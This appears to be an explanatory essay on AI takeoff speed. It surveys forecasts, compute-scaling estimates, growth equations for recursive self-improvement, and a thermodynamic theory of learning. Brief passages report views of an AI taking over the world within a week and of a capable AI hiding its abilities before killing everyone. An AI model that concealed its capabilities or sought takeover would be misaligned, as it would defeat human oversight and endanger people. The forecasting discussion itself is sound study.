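# AI takeoff speed: sudden jumps in capability or gradual, irreversible change

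## What takeoff speed means and why it depends on what limits intelligence

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Takeoff speed refers to how long that takes or, more loosely, how fast the world changes as a result. Writers usually call the starting point artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that does most intellectual work about as well as people do. The end point is called superintelligence. Estimates of the time between the two range from minutes to centuries, and people who agree about when AGI will arrive can disagree completely about how long takeoff will take.

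The gap matters because it is the time people have to respond. If takeoff lasted years, researchers could experiment on systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, and governments could see what was coming and legislate. People would have to rely on the safety methods they already had if it lasted only days. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the research group Forethought adds that AI-driven research would force decisions on questions such as the rights of digital beings faster than human institutions can deliberate.

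### Three questions inside one phrase

Debates about takeoff speed concern both how fast ability rises and, separately, whether it rises in jumps. Progress is continuous if no advance stands far above the earlier trend and discontinuous if one does, and either kind can be fast or slow. A commenter on the forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* gives an example of progress that is both continuous and fast. Suppose training a superhuman system takes 10^34 arithmetic operations, and training the first system able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10^33, a little under a third as many. If developers roughly triple the computation they use each year, the two systems arrive about a year apart, with no jump between them.

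The physical world can also slow takeoff, because a machine may be able to do a job for years before anyone gives it the job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), treats capability, deployment and the transformation of society as stages that may run on different timelines. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. Rewording a question can shift such forecasts by ten to fifteen years, so wording may explain some of the 69-year gap, but hardly most of it.

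### From Good's explosion to Christiano's doublings

The idea goes back to 1965, when the statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, making the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". His argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen, because it leaves open how much better each machine would be than its designer and how long each round of design would take. If the gains shrank fast enough from round to round, there would be no explosion.

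Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated takeoff speed in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects these posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011; "foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly. Yudkowsky argued that evolution produced brains and brains produced science, but the human brain itself has changed little since people began farming. He argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code would break that pattern, because each improvement would make it better at improving itself. Such an AI would make no real progress until it reached some threshold of ability, after which each gain would lead to further gains.

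Hanson looked for precedents for Yudkowsky's scenario and found them discouraging. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team on that plan for years. The team built a working hypertext system and demonstrated video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never gained a dominant position. Hanson explained that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Even so, in 2011 he called Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance worth guarding against.

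Hanson summarised the scenario as a single AI going from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in about a week, which he estimated would require more than twenty successive tenfold increases in capability. Yudkowsky rejected that arithmetic. He expected an AI to need some years of work to reach a critical point and then to improve much faster, and he added that his argument would hold equally well if the foom lasted two years instead of a week. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. So even in the founding debate, "fast" covered timescales with very different practical prospects.

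By 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky had traced part of their disagreement to what makes a mind powerful. Hanson thought it was mostly content, meaning a large stock of knowledge, routines and strategies. He compared a mind to New York, which draws people because so much is already there, and doubted that they would all leave for a better-planned city in the desert. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture. He noted that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as humans but take no part in the economy, and he guessed that researchers needed about ten more deep insights to build a working AI. Modern language models don't fit either view neatly, because they have a fairly simple architecture and learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

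According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, because people would put much more effort into AI once it reached human level, while further gains would probably get no harder to find. One of his reasons was that a human-level machine could quickly read the whole internet. A participant in the reading group asked why such a machine would not have read most of it before reaching human level. Language models did absorb much of the internet while they were still well short of human ability.

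In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano measures takeoff by economic growth rather than elapsed time. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. That is growth of a little under 3 per cent a year. A slow takeoff would mean four years of growth averaging about 19 per cent a year before the first year of 100 per cent growth.

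He expected that it would, because building a slightly worse version of something is easier than building the thing itself, and a slightly worse AGI would already transform the world. The historical record mostly supports him. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for times when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one such case between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are very rough, so even these exceptions are uncertain.

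In 2021, Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay passage by passage, and the two then debated it in a chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky granted that every powerful system has a precursor, but denied that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology must have even 10 per cent of the effect. For example, an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical but produced little power. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added only modestly to earlier techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have made less than a tenth of the progress humans made towards reaching the Moon.

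Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or building technology, so an easy change could bring large gains that evolution had not yet made. AI companies, by contrast, want useful machines and will make easy improvements as soon as they can find them. Yudkowsky still took the example as proof that a small addition to a design can enormously broaden its abilities. But it is a single case from a process that had no goal of making anything useful, and it seems too little evidence to settle what engineers will find.

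Yudkowsky also objected to Christiano's test itself. He expected world output to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone, because regulators would hold back useful products and a sufficiently capable AI would hide what it could do. If he is right, the test could indicate a fast takeoff even if machine ability had risen smoothly, because it measures deployment as well as intelligence. Christiano was less of a gradualist than his reputation suggests, and gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

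### How short a "slow" takeoff can be

The term "slow takeoff" has misled many readers, because it can describe a change that takes only a few years. Tom Davidson, a researcher who built a detailed model of takeoff in 2023, predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, points out that people had been calling this kind of forecast a slow takeoff because ability climbs without a jump. The whole climb would take about four years, which is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition.

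A smooth takeoff may finish sooner than a sharp one. If ability rises gradually, weaker systems can speed up AI research for years before superintelligence, whereas in a sharp takeoff that help comes only near the end. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term* makes this its main objection to the word "slow" and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Its commenters also disagreed about how long Christiano's version would last, with one estimating a year and a half and another perhaps five to ten years.

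### Cotra's measure

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposes measuring takeoff speed by progress in physical technologies. She starts with the average pace at which people have improved batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and similar technologies over the past twenty years or so. She then supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields would then make in each calendar year.

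In what she calls the classic fast view, AI fully automates AI research and then becomes vastly superhuman within months through better software alone. Physical technology barely changes during that time, but afterwards inventions that would have taken people centuries arrive in months, weeks or even days. In her slow view, AI also improves AI at an accelerating rate, but only once machines can do the physical work behind AI as well, such as making the chips. The physical world would therefore show signs of change earlier, and would still become unrecognisable within years. She suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect no takeoff at all, with automated science speeding research up modestly or merely keeping it from slowing down.

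This helps explain why people who expect AGI within a few years disagree so widely about the danger. Cotra thinks many of those who aren't worried expect AGI soon but think AI will take a very long time to transform the world. She adds that some of them also use "AGI" to mean something less advanced, which makes the takeoff they appear to predict longer. Her example of an arms race shows why takeoff speed matters. A country six months ahead in AI might be centuries ahead in weapons if the fast view is correct, but about six months ahead if there is no takeoff.

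Her measure is based on something people could observe, whereas "superintelligence" is vague. But there is no agreed way to add a year of progress in batteries to a year of progress in spacecraft. The measure also tracks change in the physical world well but would register change in capability late, because on the fast view it would stay low during the months when AI was becoming superhuman.

### The vocabulary of training

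Most measurements of capability come from neural networks, the kind of program behind today's leading AI systems. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Training sets the weights. A language model starts with random ones. The training program feeds it text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers call this first stage pretraining, and later stages teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. In most products, the weights then stay fixed while people use the system.

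Compute is short for computing resources, which Sarma and colleagues define as the processing power, hardware and capacity needed to develop and run AI. Researchers often count it in arithmetic operations. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so forecasters also use the term effective compute, which means physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a laboratory runs four times as many operations as last year, and its methods need a third as many for the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

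Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. For each token (a word or a piece of one), researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average over all the tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of about 2.08, and raising that probability to 1/4 lowers the loss to about 1.39. The loss is also called log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of perplexity, the number of equally likely options among which the model is in effect guessing. In these examples, the perplexity is 8 and then 4. Loss is a precise measure, but it doesn't show whether a model can do a job such as running a laboratory.

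Researchers measure AI capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and a capabilities index combines many of them into a single score. The research organisation Epoch AI makes one, the ECI, and the AI company Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI. An index can outlast any one test because researchers can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. But its units are a convention, so steady progress on the index need not feel steady. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark, but the same tripling from 66 to 200 transforms society.

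### Two accounts of the limit

All these instruments measure the progress machines have made so far. To predict how fast machines will improve, a forecaster also needs a view of what limits them.

On the compute-based account, the amount and speed of computation, and how efficiently algorithms use it, limit machine intelligence. More chips, faster chips and better software all raise the limit, and forecasters can write growth equations for each. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine minds running a million times faster than human ones, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He saw no reason such minds should take as long as human engineers to design the next generation of computers.

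According to the history-based account, intelligence is limited by what a system has already learned. Learning leaves lasting structure, which a neural network stores in its weights, and that structure constrains what the system can learn next. Extra computation may speed up learning without removing these constraints, and one theory holds that some of the changes are irreversible. The order in which a system learned things would then matter, as well as the amount of computation used to train it.

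Neither account by itself implies a fast or slow takeoff. Someone who thinks compute is the limit can still expect a slow takeoff because chip factories take years to build, and Cotra's slow view depends on a delay of that kind. If learning is the limit, one can still expect decisive change to come early and quickly, provided a short burst of learning is enough to establish a structure that would take years to undo.

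## The case that compute, scale and speed set the limit

The compute-based account starts from a difference between brains and computers. A brain has a roughly fixed size and speed, and its knowledge dies with it. A program runs on any sufficiently powerful machine, and its operators can pause it, speed it up, or copy it along with everything it has learned. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists these and other advantages of digital systems and argues that all of them grow with more computation. People benefit much less from faster computers because they don't get any faster themselves.

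The report counts a system as superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and finishes perhaps ten times sooner. The argument that computation could get AI to this level starts with a system about as able as a typical person. Developers then run millions or billions of instances of it, each orders of magnitude faster. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to see how this could fall short of superintelligence, even if no single instance became cleverer. On this view, the main question is how long people can keep adding computation.

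### How computation becomes ability

The most familiar route is a larger training run. Developers build a network with more weights, feed it more text and use more compute to set the weights. Prediction error falls along an approximate power law, so each tenfold increase in compute removes a similar fraction of the error that training can still reduce. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used between 100,000 and a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2 had about four years earlier. GPT-2 wrote grammatical text that meant very little, while GPT-4 could write code and answer sophisticated questions about science, law and history. Data has to grow along with the network, so size alone doesn't explain the gain. DeepMind's Chinchilla model beat larger models trained on too little text.

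Developers can also spend computation after training, by letting the model think for longer. The model may reason at length before it answers, or make many attempts from which a checking program picks the best. Within limits, training and thinking time can substitute for each other. In experiments with a simple board game, which Forethought cites, Andy Jones found in 2021 that a tenfold increase in training compute cut the compute needed during play by a factor of about fifteen. A company that can't yet afford to train a better model can therefore get some of that model's performance by letting its current model think longer on the few questions it cares about most.

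Faster thinking brings each answer sooner but doesn't make it better. A researcher who thinks thirty times as fast gets through a month of thought in a day. Speed matters because research contains long sequences in which each step depends on the one before, and hiring more people can't shorten those. But Genewein and colleagues point out that a machine still has to wait for cells to grow and factories to be built, and that it can't simulate everything precisely enough to skip the experiment.

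Finally, developers can run more copies. Each human expert takes decades to educate, but once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. Identical copies can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. Forethought estimates that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the supply of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. If developers used both gains entirely to run more copies, the AI population would grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4 per cent for human research effort.

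In some kinds of work, many copies of an average mind are a poor substitute for a brilliant one. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player alive, won a game against "the world". Four world-class players suggested moves for the world team, and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. Forethought uses the game to argue that counting copies understates what AI could contribute, since developers can choose to run fewer but smarter models.

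Faster thinking usually speeds up research more than extra researchers do. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, imagine an AI company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Under their median assumptions, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress only about 2.8 times as fast, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. Thinking 30 times as fast makes it about 5.5 times as fast. Together, the two changes provide 900 times as much thinking but make progress about 15 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers and other methods gave a wide range of estimates for this speedup, and Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious median of 8.

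A gain in effective compute would probably go toward a combination of more AI copies, faster thinking and greater capability. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Davidson and Houlden cite, guesses that a millionfold gain might provide a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable.

### Why brute force is not enough

Genewein and colleagues warn that simply giving a brute-force search more compute fails in nearly every domain outside toy problems, and even in chess. Their warning applies to the simplest version of the argument from scale, which treats intelligence as search. On this view, planning is a search through possible futures and learning is a search through possible models of the world, so a machine that can search more should be more intelligent. The best-known source for this idea is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's essay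 *The Bitter Lesson* (2019).

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by about 35. A program with a thousand times as much compute could look slightly less than two moves further. Strong programs improved mainly by searching more selectively. They learned which moves to examine and how to estimate who is winning without playing the game out. DeepMind's AlphaZero acquired both skills by playing against itself. Its network guided a search, the search found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and training then taught the network to choose those moves directly. AlphaZero used a great deal of computation, but much of it went into making later searches more efficient.

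One of the better theoretical arguments for the compute-based account comes from the study of ideal agents. AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and plans accordingly. No computer can run it, but some programs approximate it and improve as they get more compute, which suggests that machine intelligence has no natural stopping point near the human level. However, the brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing compute for steady gains in intelligence, and Genewein and colleagues describe them as more interesting in theory than in practice.

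Supporters can fairly answer that effective compute already includes better algorithms, which are what make search feasible. But this answer also partly supports the history-based account, because much of what makes a search efficient is what the system has learned before. If that learning also narrowed what the system could learn later, the next improvement would take more compute than it otherwise would.

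One obstacle on Genewein and colleagues' own list is of this kind. They imagine training a modern model on the usual quantity of text, but with scientific content that stops before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Today's models may likewise be confined to the concepts that people have already worked out. The compute-based reply is that a vast number of fast, human-level systems could still amount to a superintelligent organisation. That seems right for problems that can be solved by more work with existing concepts, but it is less convincing for problems that need new ones, because every copy would lack the same concepts.

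### How much room is left

How far these routes can take AI depends on how much more computation people can add. Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual growth rates from the past decade. Computation per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in effective compute. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

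Even if investors stopped increasing their spending each year, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual reduction, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The report's examples of work that could become cheap include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Reasoning at today's level would become a commodity even if the best models stopped improving. Costs might fall more slowly for the most valuable work, though, if it continually requires larger models.

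In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought estimated that the largest training runs could grow by another factor of about 10,000 before running into limits on electrical power and other constraints, probably within a decade. If algorithms kept improving in the same proportion to compute as before, they would become about 1,000 times as efficient over the same period, and effective training compute would grow ten-million-fold. That is more than the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but over ten years it averages about fivefold a year, half the recent pace. The compute available for running models could also grow 10,000-fold. The product of all three factors, which MacAskill and Moorhouse use as a measure of total AI research effort, would rise by a factor of 10^11.

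Those figures assume that AI does little to speed up the search for better algorithms. In a faster scenario, AI improves the algorithms used to build better AI, and the algorithmic gain over the decade rises from 1,000-fold to a billionfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought there was a roughly even chance that this feedback loop would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating.

A billionfold gain is possible only if today's software is extremely wasteful. The usual evidence for such waste comes from the brain. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. They assume that the first AI able to take over AI research will need about 10^28 operations to train, which would make its training about 10,000 times less efficient than a person's. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that the gap is between a hundredfold and a millionfold.

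They then estimate how far human learning is from the best any algorithm could do. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, which is far too few for its size by the standards of language models. People also spend only part of the day studying their own field, often from badly presented material. And evolution had to build the brain from slow cells that can't copy a useful setting from one region to another. Multiplying these and similar factors gives a further gap of between 10^4 and 10^14, with the upper figure cut to 10^10 in case some gains were counted twice. In total, software could improve by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16 after AI takes over AI research.

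Davidson and Houlden are open about how much of this is guesswork. The largest item, a factor of up to 100,000, comes from assuming that a rule about how much data language models need also applies to the brain. The estimate also assumes that a brain with thousands of years of experience would keep learning well throughout, which anyone who holds the history-based account would dispute.

Better chips, and more of them, would extend the range further. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that AI-driven progress could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) through software, 6 through better chip technology and 5 through building more chips. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would add another 9.

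In recent years, a jump in ability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has taken roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If that relationship held, 13 orders of magnitude of software progress would amount to only about four such jumps. Four jumps beyond human level would still be an enormous change, but steady exponential growth in compute may produce only steady growth in ability, which matters for takeoff speed. No one knows how the two are related so far above today's systems.

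Text could also run out before electricity does. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the stock of high-quality human writing later this decade. They argue that compute can produce more data. Models can practise in simulations, and the best results of long thinking can become training material for the next model, much as AlphaZero's searches did. Some evidence suggests that training a model on its own unfiltered output makes it worse, so the method depends on telling good answers from bad ones. That is easy in chess and often possible in mathematics, but much harder for a business plan or a new scientific concept.

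### The feedback loop

Most of the growth described so far could happen with people finding the better algorithms, though they would find it increasingly difficult. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, according to economic research that Genewein and colleagues cite. Human institutions took decades to assemble that workforce. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could multiply its digital researchers by 18 in about fifteen months at no extra cost. Without new or cheaper chips, only the threefold gain a year from algorithms would remain, and the same expansion would take just over two and a half years.

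Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) extends this argument to the point where AI does all the work of AI research. Every improvement in software then also enlarges or improves the workforce that looks for the next one. If that effect were strong enough, progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The two main obstacles are that experiments need chips as well as researchers, and that each new model takes time to train.

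The standard way to analyse the loop is with a growth equation from economics:

growth rate of S = k × R^a × S^(−b)

S is the level of software, R is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the initial pace. Davidson and Houlden count software as doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies on the same chips. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 0.6, twice the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of the new researchers repeat others' work and they all compete for the same chips. The exponent b measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If b is 0.5, each doubling of software slows progress by about 30 per cent unless research effort grows.

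The ratio r = a/b is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If effort and software are both growing at steady rates, the right-hand side of the equation must stay constant. Doubling R multiplies that side by 2^a, so S must double a/b times to cancel the increase.

If AI does all the research on fixed chips, doubling S doubles the effective number of researchers. R then grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate of S becomes proportional to S^(a−b). Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter if a is greater than b, that is, if r is above 1. They all take the same time if r is exactly 1 and get longer if r is below 1.

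Most technologies that help improve themselves have an r far below 1. Forethought's example is the Xerox 914, the first successful commercial plain-paper copier, released in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, including some who were working on the next copier at Xerox. This created a feedback loop in photocopier research, but it died out almost at once.

Takeoff can be gradual even when r is above 1. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, r is 1.2. If the first doubling then takes 12 months, each later one takes about 7 per cent less time than the last, so the second takes about 11.2 months and the eleventh takes 6. The infinite series of doublings adds up to about 15 years. If a is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the last. The table shows how long software would take to improve a thousandfold, which is ten doublings, and then to do so twice more.

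| r | First thousandfold gain | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7.5 years | 3.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 1.0 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 13.9 years | 27.9 years | 55.7 years |

These cases would lead to very different outcomes over decades, but they would be hard to tell apart for the first few years. If both paths started on the same day, the r = 1.2 path would be only about five months ahead of the r = 0.8 path after three doublings, and measurements of software progress are much too rough to confirm such a small difference quickly.

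The ratio also leaves out most of what determines how long the process takes. Davidson and Houlden's median values are a = 0.3 and b = 0.25. Their r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last, so a series that began with a 12-month doubling would take 29 years to finish. They assume instead that software, measured in their units, has recently doubled every three months, and that automating AI research immediately makes progress eight times as fast. The first doubling then takes about 11 days, and the series would finish in about 11 months. Their scenario is fast mostly because of this starting speed, and r determines whether the speed lasts.

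The value of r would not stay constant either. Davidson and Houlden subtract the same amount from it with every doubling, so that it reaches zero when software reaches its limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on. A more distant limit therefore makes the acceleration last longer and lets software improve further overall. Their range for the starting value of r is 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both a loop that fades immediately and one that accelerates very quickly.

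The software loop is the quickest of three. Davidson and colleagues also describe one in which AI designs better chips and another in which robots build more chip factories. They think both would probably accelerate too, but more slowly at first. Training a new leading model takes about three months, while producing a large stock of new chips takes many months and building a factory takes years. If the software loop could not keep accelerating on its own, an explosion could still come later through chips and factories, and people would have more warning of it.

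### What a true singularity would require

In the 15-year example, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Taken literally, this means software would become infinitely good on a particular date. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and the equation produces one whenever r stays above 1. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives a similar threshold and shows how limits on power and bandwidth could rule the singularity out. Few if any researchers expect a real system to become infinitely capable, so the question is how far real progress would follow the curve before the equation stops applying.

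In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that the singularity depends heavily on treating the feedback as continuous. In the equation, every tiny improvement immediately helps produce the next one, but in a laboratory, an AI system has to design, build and test its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time.

Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows each year by the square of its current level. If the gains feed back continuously, capability becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the gains arrive only at the end of each year, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, more than three million. That growth is faster than any exponential, but capability never becomes infinite.

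According to Ord's singularity theorem, capability that grows in separate generations becomes infinite in a finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. If the generation times add up to infinity, only a finite number of generations can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays below a ceiling no matter how many generations there are. If both conditions hold, infinitely many generations finish by a fixed date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

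Suppose the first generation takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3, and so on. The total is 24 months. If the gains don't shrink too quickly, capability grows without limit as month 24 approaches, which is a singularity. This holds even if each generation adds only one point to some capability score. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a similar series in 1985. He imagined AI doing the work behind Moore's law, so that every doubling of computer speed halved the time to the next.

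If no generation can take less than 3 months, the times become 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 and so on, with no finite total. Four generations are complete by month 24, and each later year brings four more. From then on, capability grows sixteenfold a year if each generation doubles it, or linearly if each generation adds a fixed amount. Neither case produces a singularity, and by the theorem, even enormous gains per generation would not produce one.

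Ord thinks a floor of this kind is very likely. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting its scaffolding, the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and instructions. But scaffolding is a small part of what makes a system good at research, and Ord expects the gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if the model underneath stays the same. Designing better pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips can take decades. AI could shorten these longer loops considerably without bringing any close to zero. Growth would then speed up as AI took over more of the research, settle at a fast exponential rate as generation times approached the floor, and finally level off as capability neared some limit.

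How soon a floor on the time between model generations matters depends on how fast software is improving at the start. In the 15-year example, the first twenty doublings take about 11 years, and none takes less than three months. If each generation delivered one doubling, software would improve a millionfold before a three-month floor made any difference. With Davidson and Houlden's initial doubling time of 11 days, the floor would matter at once. To keep that pace, each three-month generation would have to deliver about eight doublings, a 256-fold improvement, unless much of the progress came from changes that didn't require a new model.

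The theorem also applies to whatever quantity a researcher chooses to measure. Most of the recent models track computing efficiency, so Ord calls what they predict an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He considers this a lower limit on what could happen, since AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent. Yet even a singularity in effective compute could leave AI worse than people at some kinds of work. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and performance may level off where no such check exists.

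The difference between infinite and very fast growth matters less in practice than in the mathematics. If capability doubles every generation, a thousandfold improvement takes three and a half years with the three-month floor and just under two years without it. Even a loop that never accelerated could be dangerous. Ord notes that if AI made AI research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed there, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old human rate.

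## The case that learning itself sets the limit

Growth equations such as Davidson and Houlden's treat software as a quantity that doubles. They leave out what happens inside a network while it learns, which sets the limit according to the history-based account.

*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (Okanohara, 2026) is the most mathematical version of that account. Its author, Daisuke Okanohara of the Japanese company Preferred Networks, applies the mathematics that physicists use for heat and disorder to training. He starts from the puzzle that a network trained on raw text ends up with useful concepts nobody could have read directly from the text, even though a standard result in information theory holds that processing data can't add to the information the data carry about their source. Other researchers had proposed epiplexity as a measure of the structure that an observer with limited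 computing power can extract from data. Okanohara asks what a system must expend to take in that structure within a limited time.

### Training as a moving cloud

Suppose a laboratory trains the same network many times, each time with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Each setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, so the runs form a cloud of points. Okanohara describes the cloud by a probability distribution, q, which gives the share of runs in each region. During training, the cloud drifts towards settings that do well on the task, and it usually shrinks. In practice a laboratory may train only one large network, so most of the runs in the cloud are hypothetical.

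In his main model, each run moves downhill on an objective, Φ, which is a measure of error such as pretraining loss. Random noise also pushes it about. The strength of the noise is T, which he calls a temperature by analogy, and the spread of the cloud is its entropy, H. He combines them into a quantity called free energy:

F = E[Φ] − T·H

E[Φ] is the average error across the cloud. Free energy falls when the average error falls, but it rises when the cloud shrinks. If training cuts the average error by 5 and the entropy by 2, and T is 0.1, free energy falls by 4.8.

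Okanohara then measures how fast the cloud is moving. At each moment, he squares the speed of the flow at every point and averages the result over the cloud. Adding this up over all of training gives what he calls entropy production, written Σ, which measures how far and how fast the cloud moved. He notes in a footnote that this isn't the entropy production of ordinary thermodynamics, which involves heat passing into the surroundings.

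Because Σ depends on the square of the speed, making the same shift faster increases Σ. If the whole cloud shifts by 3 units in one unit of time at a steady speed, Σ is 3² × 1 = 9. If it makes the same shift in half the time, its speed is 6 and Σ is 6² × 0.5 = 18.

For noisy descent on a fixed objective, the free energy lost during training exactly equals the entropy production:

F(start) − F(end) = Σ

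In real training, developers change the step size as they go, which adds terms to this equation, and the noise often includes occasional large jolts that the simple model leaves out.

### The speed limit

The other quantity needed is the distance between two clouds. The starting cloud is like a heap of sand that someone has to reshape into the final cloud. The squared Wasserstein distance, W², is the average squared distance the grains travel under the plan that makes this average smallest.

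The cheapest way to make the move in one unit of time is to send every grain straight to its destination at constant speed, which gives an entropy production of exactly W². Any other route costs more. Okanohara calls this result the Epistemic Speed Limit:

Σ ≥ W²

If training lasts for a time τ instead, the minimum becomes W²/τ. Halving the time doubles the minimum cost, and with unlimited time the cost could approach zero. This part is pure geometry and holds for any training method. Combining it with the free-energy equation gives a further result that holds only for noisy descent on a fixed objective. Over one unit of time,

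fall in E[Φ] ≥ W² + T × (H at start − H at end)

In an example with a single weight, the runs start in a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and end in one with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. In one dimension, the squared distance between two normal distributions is the squared difference of their means plus the squared difference of their standard deviations, so W² = 9 + 0.25 = 9.25. Halving the standard deviation lowers the entropy by ln 2, or about 0.69. At T = 0.1 this adds 0.07, so the average objective must fall by at least 9.32 over one unit of time.

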